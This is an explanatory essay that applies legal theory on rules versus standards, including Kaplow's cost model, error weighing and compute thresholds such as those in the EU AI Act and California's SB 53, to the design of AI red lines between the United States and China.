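# Bright-line rules and standards: what legal theory says about designing red lines between rival AI powers

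## What rules, standards and red lines are

Rules and standards are the two basic forms of a legal command. A rule, also called a bright line, specifies in advance exactly what people may not do, so whoever judges a case afterwards only has to establish the facts. A standard forbids conduct in general terms and leaves the judge of each case to decide exactly what it forbids. In the usual example, a legislature can tell drivers to go no faster than 55 miles per hour (a rule) or to drive at a safe speed (a standard). A police officer with a radar gun can enforce the rule without judging what is safe, but enforcing the standard requires someone to decide whether, for example, 50 miles per hour was safe on a particular road in the rain.

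American lawyers have argued over the choice between rules and standards for about a century, and economists who study law joined them in the 1970s. Governments face the same choice when they set limits for one another. A state that wants to deter a rival can name a precise act or quantity it will not tolerate, or it can warn against "provocation" and decide later what counts. The choice now arises for artificial intelligence, where the United States and China may each want to limit what the other builds.

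### Two drivers at a railway crossing

Law teachers often explain the difference between rules and standards with two U.S. Supreme Court decisions, seven years apart, about what a driver must do before crossing a railway. In the first, *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Nathan Goodman's widow had sued the railroad after a train running at sixty miles an hour or more killed him at a crossing. He had slowed his truck to five or six miles an hour, but on her account a railway building 243 feet up the line hid the track until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. A jury found for the widow, and the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle to look. He accepted that juries generally decide what due care requires, but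 he thought that where the right conduct is clear, it should be "laid down once for all by the Courts".

Later, John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, stopped his truck at a railroad crossing, looked and listened. A string of box cars on a side track blocked his view to the north, and he heard neither bell nor whistle. When he drove on to the main track, a passenger train struck his truck. The trial judge ruled for the railroad without letting the jury decide the case, and the appeals court affirmed, relying on Goodman.

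In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo considered what would have happened if Pokora had got out of his truck to look for a train. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so a train that was out of sight when a driver looked could hit him after he had walked back and set off again. Pokora also had no sensible place to leave the truck. The railroad might have shunted the box cars into it on the side track, and if he had parked at the curb, the walk to the rails and back would have made his observations worthless. Cardozo called the precaution uncommon, very likely futile and sometimes dangerous. The Court limited *Goodman* and held that a jury should decide whether Pokora had used reasonable caution.

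So the law moved from a rule to a standard, but less cleanly than the classroom version suggests. Cardozo thought the result in Goodman was correct, because the driver had eighteen feet of clear space in which he could have seen the train and failed to look. The Court discarded only the instruction to get out, which Cardozo described as unnecessary to the earlier decision. Holmes's rule was also less strict than it sounds, since it applied only to a driver who could not "be sure otherwise", which is a matter of judgment. Some state courts had a much stricter rule at the time. In Pennsylvania, a driver had to stop at every crossing, however clear the track.

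### Before or after the act

The most useful definition of the two forms is that a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets its content after. Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, uses this definition in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) to model the costs of each form. His example in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) is water pollution. Under a rule, the government publishes a list of hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. Under a standard, the law forbids the release of "hazardous substances", and a court decides whether a chemical was hazardous after someone has released it.

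Defined this way, the distinction does not depend on the wording of the law. Suppose the statute has no list, but everyone knows that the court will follow a recent government study of which chemicals are dangerous. Kaplow treats that law as essentially a rule, because a factory owner can learn its content beforehand by reading the study. The definition also separates timing from detail. Rules can be more detailed than standards, though people tend to assume the opposite. A tax code is a body of rules, and it draws far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what tax a person ought to pay. Standards can also be applied crudely, since a jury in a small negligence case will not hear ten experts even if the law's open wording would allow it.

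Kaplow's test also helps clear up confusion over the terms. Holmes called the duty to get out of the car a "standard", but under this test it was a rule, since drivers could know of it before they reached the tracks.

### How each form drifts towards the other

Few laws are pure rules or pure standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) describes a spectrum between the two and traces how a law moves along it. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour starts out as a rule. Then a court excuses a driver who sped up to avoid a collision, and another who was taking a sick friend to the hospital. If such excuses are rare, the limit is still a rule, though an impure one. If judges grant them often and unpredictably, drivers no longer know what speed is lawful, and the posted limit becomes one consideration among several. Exceptions have this effect only when they are unpredictable.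 A rule that gives custody of a child to the mother unless she is addicted to drugs is more complicated than one without the exception, but a lawyer can still predict how it will apply.

Standards move the other way, becoming more like rules through precedent. Korobkin's example is a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. A court decides that an apartment without heat is not habitable. If three more courts each consider the question afresh and agree, the law is still a standard, even though it has produced the same answer four times. Once a court treats the earlier decision as settling the question, the standard contains a rule about heating, though whether leaking roofs or insects make an apartment uninhabitable may remain open for years. A court can speed this up by listing the factors it will weigh, as a California court did with six factors for contracts that excuse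 a business from its own negligence. Such a list narrows the argument, but the outcome remains uncertain as long as nobody knows how much each factor counts.

Both kinds of drift require someone whose decisions others treat as final. Domestic law assumes that such a person exists.

### The usual case for each

*Rules and Standards in International Law* (Bodansky, 2003) collects lawyers' common arguments, most of them from domestic law. Rules are predictable, so people can tell beforehand what is allowed and have fewer disputes to take to court. Rules also restrain the judges and officials who apply them. Having to respond in a set way to set facts leaves them little room for favoritism, which is why lawmakers who distrust the courts tend to write rules.

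The main criticism of rules is that they fit their purposes poorly. A 55-mph speed limit, applied as written, would penalize an ambulance on its way to an accident. This is over-inclusion: the rule covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid. A ban on cars in a park has the opposite fault, under-inclusion, if it still allows motorcycles. Standards avoid both errors in principle, because the judge can look at all the facts. They also adapt more easily to change. When engineers invent a better safety device, a duty of "reasonable care" can come to include it without new legislation, whereas a rule that names the old device would have to be amended.

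A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because its drafters must think through the cases in advance, but it takes less work to apply.

These claims describe tendencies, and several depend on conditions that may not hold between states. Predictability is worth less if people use their knowledge of exactly where a limit lies to get around it. A standard fits the facts better only if the person applying it is competent and reasonably impartial.

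### Red lines, triggers and consequences

A red line is a limit that one state declares, or several agree on, backed by the threat of a harmful response if it is crossed. Scholars agree on little beyond that. *Assessing Red Lines in the US-China-Taiwan Trilateral Relationship*, a Stanford thesis, divides a red line into a situational threshold, a demand, a threat and a justification. A simpler division into trigger and consequence is enough for choosing between rules and standards. The trigger identifies the conduct that crosses the line, and the consequence identifies what follows. Legal rules have the same two parts, a set of triggering facts and a legal result.

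A red line's trigger and consequence need separate attention, because a state can be precise about one and vague about the other. President Barack Obama's warning to Syria in August 2012 was vague about both. He described the trigger as "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" and the consequence as a change in his calculus. In the same answer he spoke of enormous consequences but did not name any.

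A year later, a chemical attack near Damascus tested the wording. Doctors Without Borders reported that three hospitals had received 3,600 patients within three hours, of whom 355 died. As ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) recounted, journalists had by then shortened the trigger to any use of chemical weapons by Syria against its own people, and the office of the Speaker of the House declared the line "blatantly crossed". Under Obama's actual words, whether Syria had crossed the line still depended on how much gas was "a whole bunch" and whether he had meant one attack or several. Journalists and opponents had in effect rewritten his standard as a rule and held him to it.

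Climate agreements use both rules and standards. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrialized countries' greenhouse gas emissions for the years 2008 to 2012. *Table 2 Annex B parties to the Kyoto Protocol* lists the limits as percentages of each party's emissions in a base year or period, such as 92 for the European Community, 94 for Japan and 108 for Australia. These limits are rules, because once the parties have agreed how to measure emissions, anyone can check whether a party has met its limit. The objective of the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, is a standard. Under Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, the parties aim to hold greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but the article does not define "dangerous". Neither provision is a red line,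 because neither threatens retaliation, but a state could use either kind of wording to define what would trigger it.

"Dangerous" has since gained something close to a numerical definition. Researchers proposed defining it in degrees of warming, and the paper *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* reviews their proposals. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments undertook to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. According to Just Security, the International Court of Justice held in July 2025 that 1.5°C had become the parties' agreed primary goal. The court's opinion carries legal weight but is not binding, according to IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations*. International standards can therefore become more like rules over time, much as domestic ones do, though this one took 33 years.

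### Why AI makes the choice harder

Most proposals for a numerical limit on AI use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers can estimate the total from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the training run comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If two governments agreed that neither would allow a run above 10²⁶ FLOP without notifying the other, that would be a rule. They could instead adopt a standard, such as agreeing that neither will build AI that endangers the other's security. Compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the actual concern, which is the harm the finished model could do.

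AI capability, however, grows by degrees. A state can draw a red line at a nuclear test because the test either takes place or does not. A training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model much like one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶, so a line between them does not mark a jump in danger. There is also little experience to guide where the line should go, since nobody has yet built the systems it would cover. Cardozo warned in Pokora that courts without such experience end up with "rules artificially developed, and imposed from without", a description that largely fits a compute threshold for future systems.

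This would ordinarily be an argument for a standard, and at a railway crossing it was a good one, because a jury could decide what reasonable caution required of Pokora. But neither the United States nor China has accepted a court with authority to decide whether the other's newest model endangers it. If they adopt a standard, its content will still be determined after the act, but by the accuser and the accused, each interpreting the words for itself. A bad rule would also be harder for them to replace. The Supreme Court could cut back Holmes's instruction after seven years, and the change bound both drivers and railroads. If rivals agree on the wrong numerical limit, they have to negotiate a new one, unless one of them simply violates the old one.

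## Working out how much to settle in advance

Fixing a limit in advance takes work, which lawmakers waste if the limit turns out wrong. Leaving the limit open saves that work, but someone will later have to decide what the words meant, perhaps many times. Economists who study law choose between a rule and a standard by comparing these burdens. Their method must be changed to fit rival states, but it identifies the quantities that matter and lets a reader check how large each would have to be to change the answer.

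### Pilots over sixty

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, proposed that lawmakers choose the degree of detail that minimizes the total cost of the legal system. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, credit them with predicting that lawmakers will use rules more often where people behave in similar ways, and will have to revise detailed laws more often where circumstances keep changing.

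Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) illustrates the tradeoffs with an American regulation that barred anyone from piloting a commercial flight after turning sixty. Diver assumed that the government wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. He calls the age limit transparent because everyone understands "sixtieth birthday" the same way. But it grounds many pilots who could fly safely, and it may let some younger pilots keep flying when they should stop. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" is closer to the purpose, but examiners will interpret it in different ways. The government could also publish tables of every disqualifying combination of age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and so on. Those might sort pilots accurately and leave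 little to argue about, but they would be laborious to use.

Diver doubted that cleverer drafting could avoid these trade-offs. If the age limit exempts healthy older pilots, someone has to define "healthy". The phrase "reasonably healthy" brings the vagueness back, and a test such as running five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with the ability to fly.

To compare drafts, Diver sorted their effects into four groups, loosely following Ehrlich and Posner: how well people comply, how often the law catches people it shouldn't or misses people it should, how much time and money it takes to make, and how much it takes to apply. Making a law includes getting the lawmakers to agree, which is harder when more people have to agree and when their values are further apart. Precise wording usually makes it harder still, because it exposes disagreements that vague wording lets them avoid.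 Diver therefore expected legislatures and multi-member commissions to favor vague phrases like "unreasonable risk", especially where fewer people would take part in working out the details later.

Two rival governments are a small group, but their values are further apart than those of most committees. They could agree quite easily that neither will build "dangerous" AI, because that wording doesn't commit either of them to a view of what is dangerous. This makes the agreement easier to negotiate, but negotiation is only part of the effort it will require.

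Diver had some evidence that costs shape the form of law. Of four federal agencies whose penalties he studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and the most transparent penalty standard. He also used the framework to explain why criminal codes tend to define offenses precisely and leave sentences more open. The whole population has to know what the law forbids, and officials at every level apply the definition. Far fewer officials decide sentences, and they do so only after a finding of guilt.

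### Making, learning and applying the law

Kaplow's 1992 article considers the costs in the order they arise. Lawmakers make the law, people learn it and decide what to do, and then a court or agency applies it to what they did.

A rule takes more work to write than a standard. In the water pollution example, the government has to study which substances are harmful, and in what amounts, before it can publish its list. With a standard, it can put off those studies.

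The rule is cheaper at the other two stages. A factory owner can look up a chemical on a list, but under a standard the owner has to test it or pay a lawyer to predict what a court will decide. Other owners may be paying for much the same research. If a case follows, a court applying the standard has to hear evidence about how harmful the chemical is, and the next court may hear that evidence again unless the first decision becomes a precedent.

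The government does the extra work of drafting a rule once, but the rule saves effort in learning and applying the law every time someone acts, so the frequency of the conduct matters a great deal. In Kaplow's example, many small dry cleaners dispose of the same fluids, and few of them could work out the environmental effects for themselves, so it is worth telling them in advance what to do. If hardly anyone uses a chemical, the government might pay for research and never need the answer. Conduct can be frequent even where lawsuits are few, since a clear rule may keep many people out of court.

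### When a rule costs more

The appendix to Kaplow's article reduces the comparison to a few symbols. Let k be the extra cost of drafting a rule instead of a standard, c the extra cost to each actor of learning what a standard requires, and e the extra cost of deciding a case under a standard. There are n actors, each with probability p of ending up in a case.

Choosing the standard saves k. But each of the n actors then spends c more on advice, which adds nc. On average np of them end up in a case, and each case costs e more, which adds npe. So a rule is the more expensive form only when

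k > nc + npe

This condition assumes that actors inform themselves under both rules and standards, that they then behave the same way under each, and that no decision becomes a precedent. If actors don't inform themselves under either, nobody pays for advice and the condition reduces to k > npe.

A third possibility is that people will look up a rule but won't pay for a prediction about a standard. Learning then counts against the rule, because only people under the rule spend anything on it. Call that cost r for each actor. In return, people who know the law behave better. An owner who finds a chemical on the list stops releasing it, and one who finds that it is harmless can stop paying for special disposal. If this improvement is worth b per actor, a rule costs more only when

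k + nr > nb + npe

This version leaves out the effect of better conduct on the number of cases. People normally pay r only if they expect to gain more than r from knowing the law. Kaplow points out that when the law makes people pay for all the harm they cause, and courts make no predictable mistakes, what is worthwhile for the actor is also worthwhile for society. Then b will generally exceed r, and better conduct adds to the rule's advantage even after the cost of learning the law is subtracted. Rival governments do not meet these conditions, because neither has to compensate the other for the harm it does. Knowing exactly where a limit lies can help a government that wants to do as much damage as the limit allows, just as it can help one that wants to behave well.

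### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the United States and China want to restrain each other's largest AI projects. They can either agree to cap training compute or promise not to build AI that "endangers the other's security". Over ten years, the two governments will make a total of 40 decisions about whether to go ahead with a project near the limit.

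Under the standard, each of the 40 decisions (n) requires $2 million more (c) in legal and intelligence work to predict how the rival will read the promise. One decision in 20 (p = 0.05) leads to a disputed crisis, which costs $5 billion more (e) than settling the same matter under the rule. The rule costs $0.5 billion more (k) to negotiate.

| Extra cost of the standard | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
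| Learning (nc) | 40 × $2 million | $0.08 billion |
| Applying (npe) | 40 × 0.05 × $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | | $10.08 billion |

The rule's extra drafting cost is about a twentieth of that total, so the rule is clearly the better choice. It would still be better if the chance of a crisis were one in 400 instead of one in 20.

Now suppose AI developers keep finding ways to build equally dangerous models with less compute, and the two governments have to renegotiate the number 20 times at the same cost each time. With the original negotiation, the total comes to $10.5 billion, so the two forms cost about the same. Over ten years, that would mean a new negotiation every six months.

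A rule can be worth having even if it will need revision. As Kaplow notes, legislatures and agencies keep amending tax codes and environmental regulations, and each version still guides people until the next one. But a legislature can amend its own statute by majority vote. Changing a red line requires both rivals to agree, so either can hold out for something in return.

Fon and Parisi put both effects into a model in which detail is a sliding scale. Lawmakers should keep adding detail until the next piece costs as much to write as it will be worth over all the occasions on which someone applies the law. In simplified form,

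f = N × (g + a)

where f is the cost of writing the next piece of detail, N is the number of occasions, g is the value of the better guidance and a is the saving in deciding each case. Rapid change lowers g, because details go out of date sooner. Difficult bargaining raises f. Either one calls for a vaguer law, and negotiators trying to limit AI would face both. Only a large saving per dispute, a, can outweigh them, which is what the $5 billion figure supplies in the example.

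That figure is also the easiest to get wrong. It measures how much more a dispute costs under the standard than under the rule, so e is zero if the two governments would quarrel just as bitterly over whether a compute report was honest as over what "endangers" means. The standard's extra cost then falls to $0.08 billion, and the standard is cheaper overall. If a crisis under the standard costs only $0.5 billion more than one under the rule, the total is $1.08 billion, and a single renegotiation makes the two forms cost about the same. The case for a numerical limit therefore depends on judging that the number would prevent disputes or make them much milder. Cheaper legal advice hardly affects the result.

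### Where the figures would come from

Eric Posner (the son of Ehrlich's co-author), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997), doubts that lawmakers could do this calculation. They would need to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, the expected harm, and the chance of an accident both when people know the law and when they don't. They could guess or commission studies, but studies cost money too, so they would first have to decide whether a study was worth paying for, then how much effort to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Besides, lawmakers with a study thorough enough to supply all these figures would also know what the law ought to require, and might as well enact that as a rule.

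He adds that lawmakers do nothing like this in practice. Legislatures mostly copy older law, and courts treat a line of cases as a rule when the cases agree and as a standard when they don't. Fon and Parisi are more optimistic. They compare the French civil code of 1804, the Italian code of 1865 and the German code of 1900, and find that the differences in how detailed the law is across areas of private law fit their model. Both accounts could be right, since lawmakers may arrive at the more efficient form by copying what has worked, without calculating, but governments drawing red lines around AI have much less to copy.

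Posner's objection has less force when one cost is much larger than the others, because a rough estimate is then good enough. A useful estimate also doesn't always reveal what the law should contain. Two governments can be fairly sure that a crisis over AI would be ruinous without knowing which training runs are dangerous. They then have reason to settle something in advance, but still don't know what the number should be. The objection does hold for the estimate of e, because nobody has observed two nuclear powers dispute a compute limit and compared the outcome with that of a dispute over a vague promise.

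### When the first case is a catastrophe

Lawyers and economists usually advise leaving rare and varied situations to a standard, because most of the situations a drafter might imagine will never occur, and writing rules for those is wasted work. This is sensible for ordinary accidents. If one unusual collision in a decade goes to a jury, the community pays for one trial.

But the inequality multiplies frequency by the expected cost of each case, so a rare decision can matter as much as a common one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a single decision has a one percent chance of causing a confrontation that costs $1 trillion more under a standard than under a rule. With n at 1, p at 0.01 and e at $1 trillion, npe is $10 billion, the same as for the 40 decisions in the earlier example. A government that left the matter open because it would arise only once would save drafting costs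 but risk a far larger loss.

The argument depends on negotiators knowing what to write down. If that one percent is spread over 100 different scenarios, and each needs its own clause at $0.5 billion, the clauses cost $50 billion and prevent an expected loss of $10 billion. The usual advice then applies. So a ruinous but rare event is a reason for a rule only when negotiators can describe it beforehand at a reasonable cost. They might be able to describe an AI system that takes part in launching nuclear weapons. Dangers that nobody has thought of yet have to stay under a standard, however much damage they might do.

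Another reason for domestic lawmakers to begin with a standard is that courts can fill it in later, though Kaplow is skeptical even of this. Someone still has to work out what the law should be, and until a court does so, people act without clear guidance. Waiting makes sense if it brings new information, but a court often knows little more when it rules than lawmakers knew at the start. The case before it adds only one data point, and lawmakers may learn more from a study at the outset.

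Between armed rivals, the precedent comes from a crisis. In the example with 40 decisions, suppose the first crisis would settle the meaning of the promise for good. The chance of at least one crisis is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent, so waiting for that precedent has an expected cost of about $4.4 billion. The governments would then still have to do the work they had put off.

Even this overstates the case for a standard. A court hears both sides and gives reasons that lawyers can apply to the next case, but a standoff ends when one government backs down, perhaps because it had fewer forces nearby or an election coming. Its rival may take the outcome as proof of what the promise meant, while the government that backed down may decide that it needs to be stronger next time. Some rivals learn from a close call, but they can't count on the first incident being a close call.

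### Large players with private costs

In Kaplow's model, lawmakers can learn what compliance would cost by paying for research. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, ask what happens when only the regulated parties know that cost. Their main example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold. More capital makes the whole banking system safer, but each bank bears the cost of its own, and the regulator cannot see that cost.

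In the simplest version of the model, a bank holds either high or low capital, and its cost of holding high capital is either below or above the public benefit. In an invented example, the benefit is 5, and the cost is 2 for a low-cost bank and 10 for a high-cost one. A regulator who writes a rule has to choose before any bank acts. Requiring high capital produces a net gain of 3 from a low-cost bank and a net loss of 5 from a high-cost bank, so the requirement is worthwhile only if a bank has more than a five in eight chance of having low costs.

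Under a standard such as "take due care", the banks act first and the regulator watches them before setting the requirement. This works fairly well when there are many small banks. If a large share of them raise their capital in anticipation, the regulator can infer that low costs are common. No bank gains by pretending its costs are high, because one small bank barely affects the inference. Some banks will guess too high and waste money, and others too low and have to catch up later at greater expense. Kotowski and colleagues find that a better-fitting requirement often makes up for those losses, especially when the regulator knew little about costs at first. Kaplow's comparison leaves out this advantage of standards.

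A single large bank can undermine the arrangement. Suppose raising capital late costs 4 more than raising it at the start. A low-cost bank that has waited then faces a cost of 6 instead of 2. Because the public benefit is only 5, a regulator who weighs that benefit against the bank's cost no longer wants to require the extra capital. The bank can foresee this, so it holds low capital and waits. Kotowski and colleagues call this a "credibility crisis", and the regulator's remedy is to announce a rule before the bank chooses how much capital to hold.

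The United States and China are much more like the large bank than the small ones. If they promised only to avoid "dangerous" systems, either could build quickly and then argue that stopping had become too expensive because its data centers were finished and its ministries depended on the model. Each would also have a reason to hide how little it would lose by holding back, since early restraint would invite demands for more. Kotowski and colleagues describe a similar effect in banking, where a ban on an activity becomes more likely if banks expect it and avoid the activity in advance.

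Rules aren't always better in the model when a player is large. Even calculated behavior can reveal enough about costs that the regulator prefers the standard. The remedy of moving first also depends on the model's assumption that the regulator will enforce any rule it announces. Kotowski and colleagues justify this assumption by suggesting that an agency may suffer consequences for ignoring its own rules. A state may suffer too, by losing credibility, but it has to weigh that loss against the risk of war. Once a rival has finished a training run above an agreed limit, the injured government still has to decide whether retaliation is worth the risk, however exact the limit was.

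### What domestic models take for granted

Two assumptions behind Kaplow's inequality do not hold between rival states. One is that a faithful adjudicator applies the standard. In a domestic case, the extra cost e pays for a court to inquire into the facts and try to reach the answer that the law's purpose requires. The standard is expensive to apply, but the money buys a decision that fits the case. Between rivals with no court, each side's lawyers and intelligence agencies work to support its own reading. Two governments can spend the whole $5 billion and be no closer to knowing whether the disputed system was dangerous.

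The other assumption is that actors take the law as given. A factory owner reads the list of chemicals and decides what to do, and the owner's opinion of the list makes no difference in the model. But states write the commitments they must then obey, and either can refuse to sign. A legislature may aim for the lowest total cost, but each government considers its own share of that cost.

In the invented example, the rule saves the two states about $9.6 billion, or $4.8 billion each if they split it equally. Suppose the proposed compute limit would also weaken China's position by $6 billion and strengthen the United States' by the same amount. The joint saving would be the same, but China would lose $1.2 billion by signing and would do better with the vague promise. The United States could offer compensation, or the two could move the limit to a level that divides the gains more evenly. The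 two states may therefore be unable to choose between a rule and a standard until they know where the limit would be.

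## Placing the threshold and weighing its errors

Any numerical limit on AI will catch some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones. Lowering the limit catches more projects of both kinds. To decide where to set it, negotiators need to know how much harm each kind of error does, and that depends largely on what happens to a state that crosses the limit.

### Why a proxy misfires

Schauer (1991) explains in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that over-inclusion and under-inclusion follow from what a rule is. A lawmaker starts with a purpose, such as keeping irresponsible drivers off the road. Officials can't easily check whether an applicant is responsible, so the lawmaker sets a minimum age of sixteen, which they can check. This excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive carefully and admits plenty of adults who don't. An official who treated the age limit as a rough guide, and judged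 each applicant's responsibility individually, could avoid both errors, but then the age limit would no longer decide anything. For Schauer, a rule exists only to the extent that people follow it even where doing so doesn't serve its purpose.

Cass Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion in *Problems with Rules* (1995). A general rule will be too broad for its purpose in some cases and too narrow in others, and a rule that once fitted well can become outdated as circumstances change.

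A rule that covers too much is easier to correct afterwards than one that covers too little. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. The manager can let in a well-behaved guide dog or turn away a customer with a bear, and either decision serves the sign's purpose better than following its wording would. But making the exception seems to claim less authority than extending the ban. The same is true of red lines. If the United States threatens to retaliate against training runs above some limit and then overlooks a harmless one, China has little to complain about. If it retaliates against a smaller run that it considers dangerous, China can reply that it kept to the limit. This is a reason to set the limit low and overlook harmless violations, although a state that does so often may find that its rival stops believing the threat.

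### Detail and timing

In his 1992 article, Kaplow disputes the common conclusion that standards fit their purposes better than rules do, because lawyers usually reach it by comparing a simple rule with a detailed standard. Suppose, in his hazardous chemicals example, that a rule forbids factories to release any solvent into a river, while a court applying a standard would consider how toxic the solvent was, how much the factory released and how fast the river flowed. The court will make fewer mistakes. But the government could have put the same considerations into the rule, with a permitted quantity for each solvent and rate of flow. If the government knew as much as the court, the detailed rule would allow and forbid exactly the same releases.

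A crude standard errs as badly as a crude rule. A court that looked only at whether a chemical drum had a warning label would punish some harmless releases and excuse some poisonous ones. The errors come from ignoring relevant facts, which a judge can do after the act just as a lawmaker can before it.

Schauer notes that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may produce the wrong result in a situation nobody could have imagined when it was written. AI negotiators therefore cannot eliminate every error by making a red line more detailed.

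Governments can reduce some errors by setting separate thresholds for different kinds of model. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen, and the general threshold would have missed it. Adding thresholds for other kinds of model would reduce errors further. But each would give rival governments another number to negotiate and another fact to verify, and one government cannot easily find out what data the other used. They will probably settle for a few simple thresholds and accept the errors that remain.

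### Two thresholds compared

To see how to weigh those mistakes, suppose that 100 AI projects are under way, 10 of them dangerous, and that two governments are choosing between a low threshold, A, and a high one, B.

| | Threshold A (low) | Threshold B (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects caught | 9 | 6 |
| Dangerous projects missed | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless projects caught | 30 | 5 |

A makes 31 errors and B makes nine, but the errors are of different kinds. Moving from B to A catches three more dangerous projects at the price of 25 more false alarms. If m is the cost of missing a dangerous project and f is the cost of a false alarm, A is better only when

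3m > 25f

or when a miss costs more than about 8.3 times as much as a false alarm.

The governments could also set no threshold. B catches six dangerous projects and raises five false alarms, so it is better than nothing only when 6m > 5f, or when a miss does more than about 0.83 times as much harm as a false alarm. Below that ratio, having no threshold is better than having either one.

The ratio depends on the consequence. Suppose a dangerous project would do $100 billion of harm, and either an inspection or an attack on the data center would stop it. An inspection costs $0.1 billion. An attack costs $40 billion, including the risk of retaliation. These costs are the same whether or not the project is dangerous. Missing a dangerous project then costs $100 billion minus what the response would have cost.

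| Consequence | Cost of a miss (m) | Cost of a false alarm (f) | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | $99.9 billion | $0.1 billion | $896 billion | $599 billion |
| Attack | $60 billion | $40 billion | −$660 billion | $160 billion |

The low threshold is better if crossing the line leads to an inspection, but the high one is better if it leads to an attack. In that case, the low threshold would do more damage than having no line at all, because 30 of the 39 projects above it are harmless. If an attack costs more than about $55 billion, even the high threshold, B, would not be worth having.

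The assumption that an inspection always works is generous. But if inspections prevented only a tenth of the harm, a miss would still be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the governments should still choose A. The assumption that one project in ten is dangerous matters more. If the figure were one in 20, and each threshold caught the same proportions of dangerous and harmless projects as before, a miss would have to be about 17.6 times as bad as a false alarm to justify A. Other things being equal, the threshold should be higher when dangerous projects are rarer.

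Writers on domestic AI regulation also tie the threshold to the consequence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules about how developers work from rules about what they may do with their systems. If a badly placed threshold only requires a developer to register its model, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider practically negligible next to the risks of AI. If it prevents the developer from releasing the model, they want careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss when a company should have to undergo an outside audit, and suggest reducing errors by letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions.

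Rival governments have no such regulator, and the harm from errors does not fall on them equally. If the United States attacks a harmless Chinese data center, China suffers most of the immediate damage, but if it overlooks a dangerous Chinese project, much of the harm may fall on Americans. A government that draws a red line only for its rival is therefore likely to set it too low, because the rival suffers most of the harm from false alarms. A limit that applies to both makes each government consider both errors. They may still disagree about where to set it if one of them has many more projects close to the limit.

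### Training compute as a proxy

The European Union and California both set thresholds in training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses 10²⁶ FLOP. The earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 100 days used 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cross the EU's threshold but not California's. Both laws mainly require developers to assess risks, document what they do and report incidents. Using either threshold as a red line between rivals would be much more dangerous if crossing it invited an attack.

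The case for using compute is largely practical. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) suggest asking when a quantity can first be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and probably does so anyway to plan its budget. Safety test results are available only once the model exists, and the number of users only after its release. Outsiders who monitor or operate the computing facilities may be able to verify the compute, but may be unable to see how much training data was used.

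All three considerations matter more between rival states. If two governments want to prevent a dangerous model from being built, they cannot rely on a test of the finished model, or on each other to report honestly that a project is covered. Bommasani and colleagues point to New York, where companies could decide for themselves whether an AI law applied to them and very few took the steps it required.

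Compute is a poor measure of danger, though. Models that handle different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of it. Compute also doesn't reflect how many people will use a model or for what. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, it is unclear how much of the large model's compute should count towards the small one. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use training compute alone and that it works best as an easy first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. The AI Act partly follows this approach. The regulator can also consider test results, the size of the training data and the number of business users, and a scientific panel can raise an alert about a model below the threshold.

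Developers' use of compute has also changed. Early regulations focused on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Brundage and colleagues explain that two other uses have since become more important: reinforcement learning, which trains the model further by rewarding good answers, and "test-time compute", the computation a finished model uses to work on a problem. A limit that counts only pre-training would miss both. SB 53 counts later training by the developer, including reinforcement learning, but a limit on training compute doesn't cover the compute used when the model runs. Two models with identical training totals can perform very differently if one uses much more compute to work on each problem.

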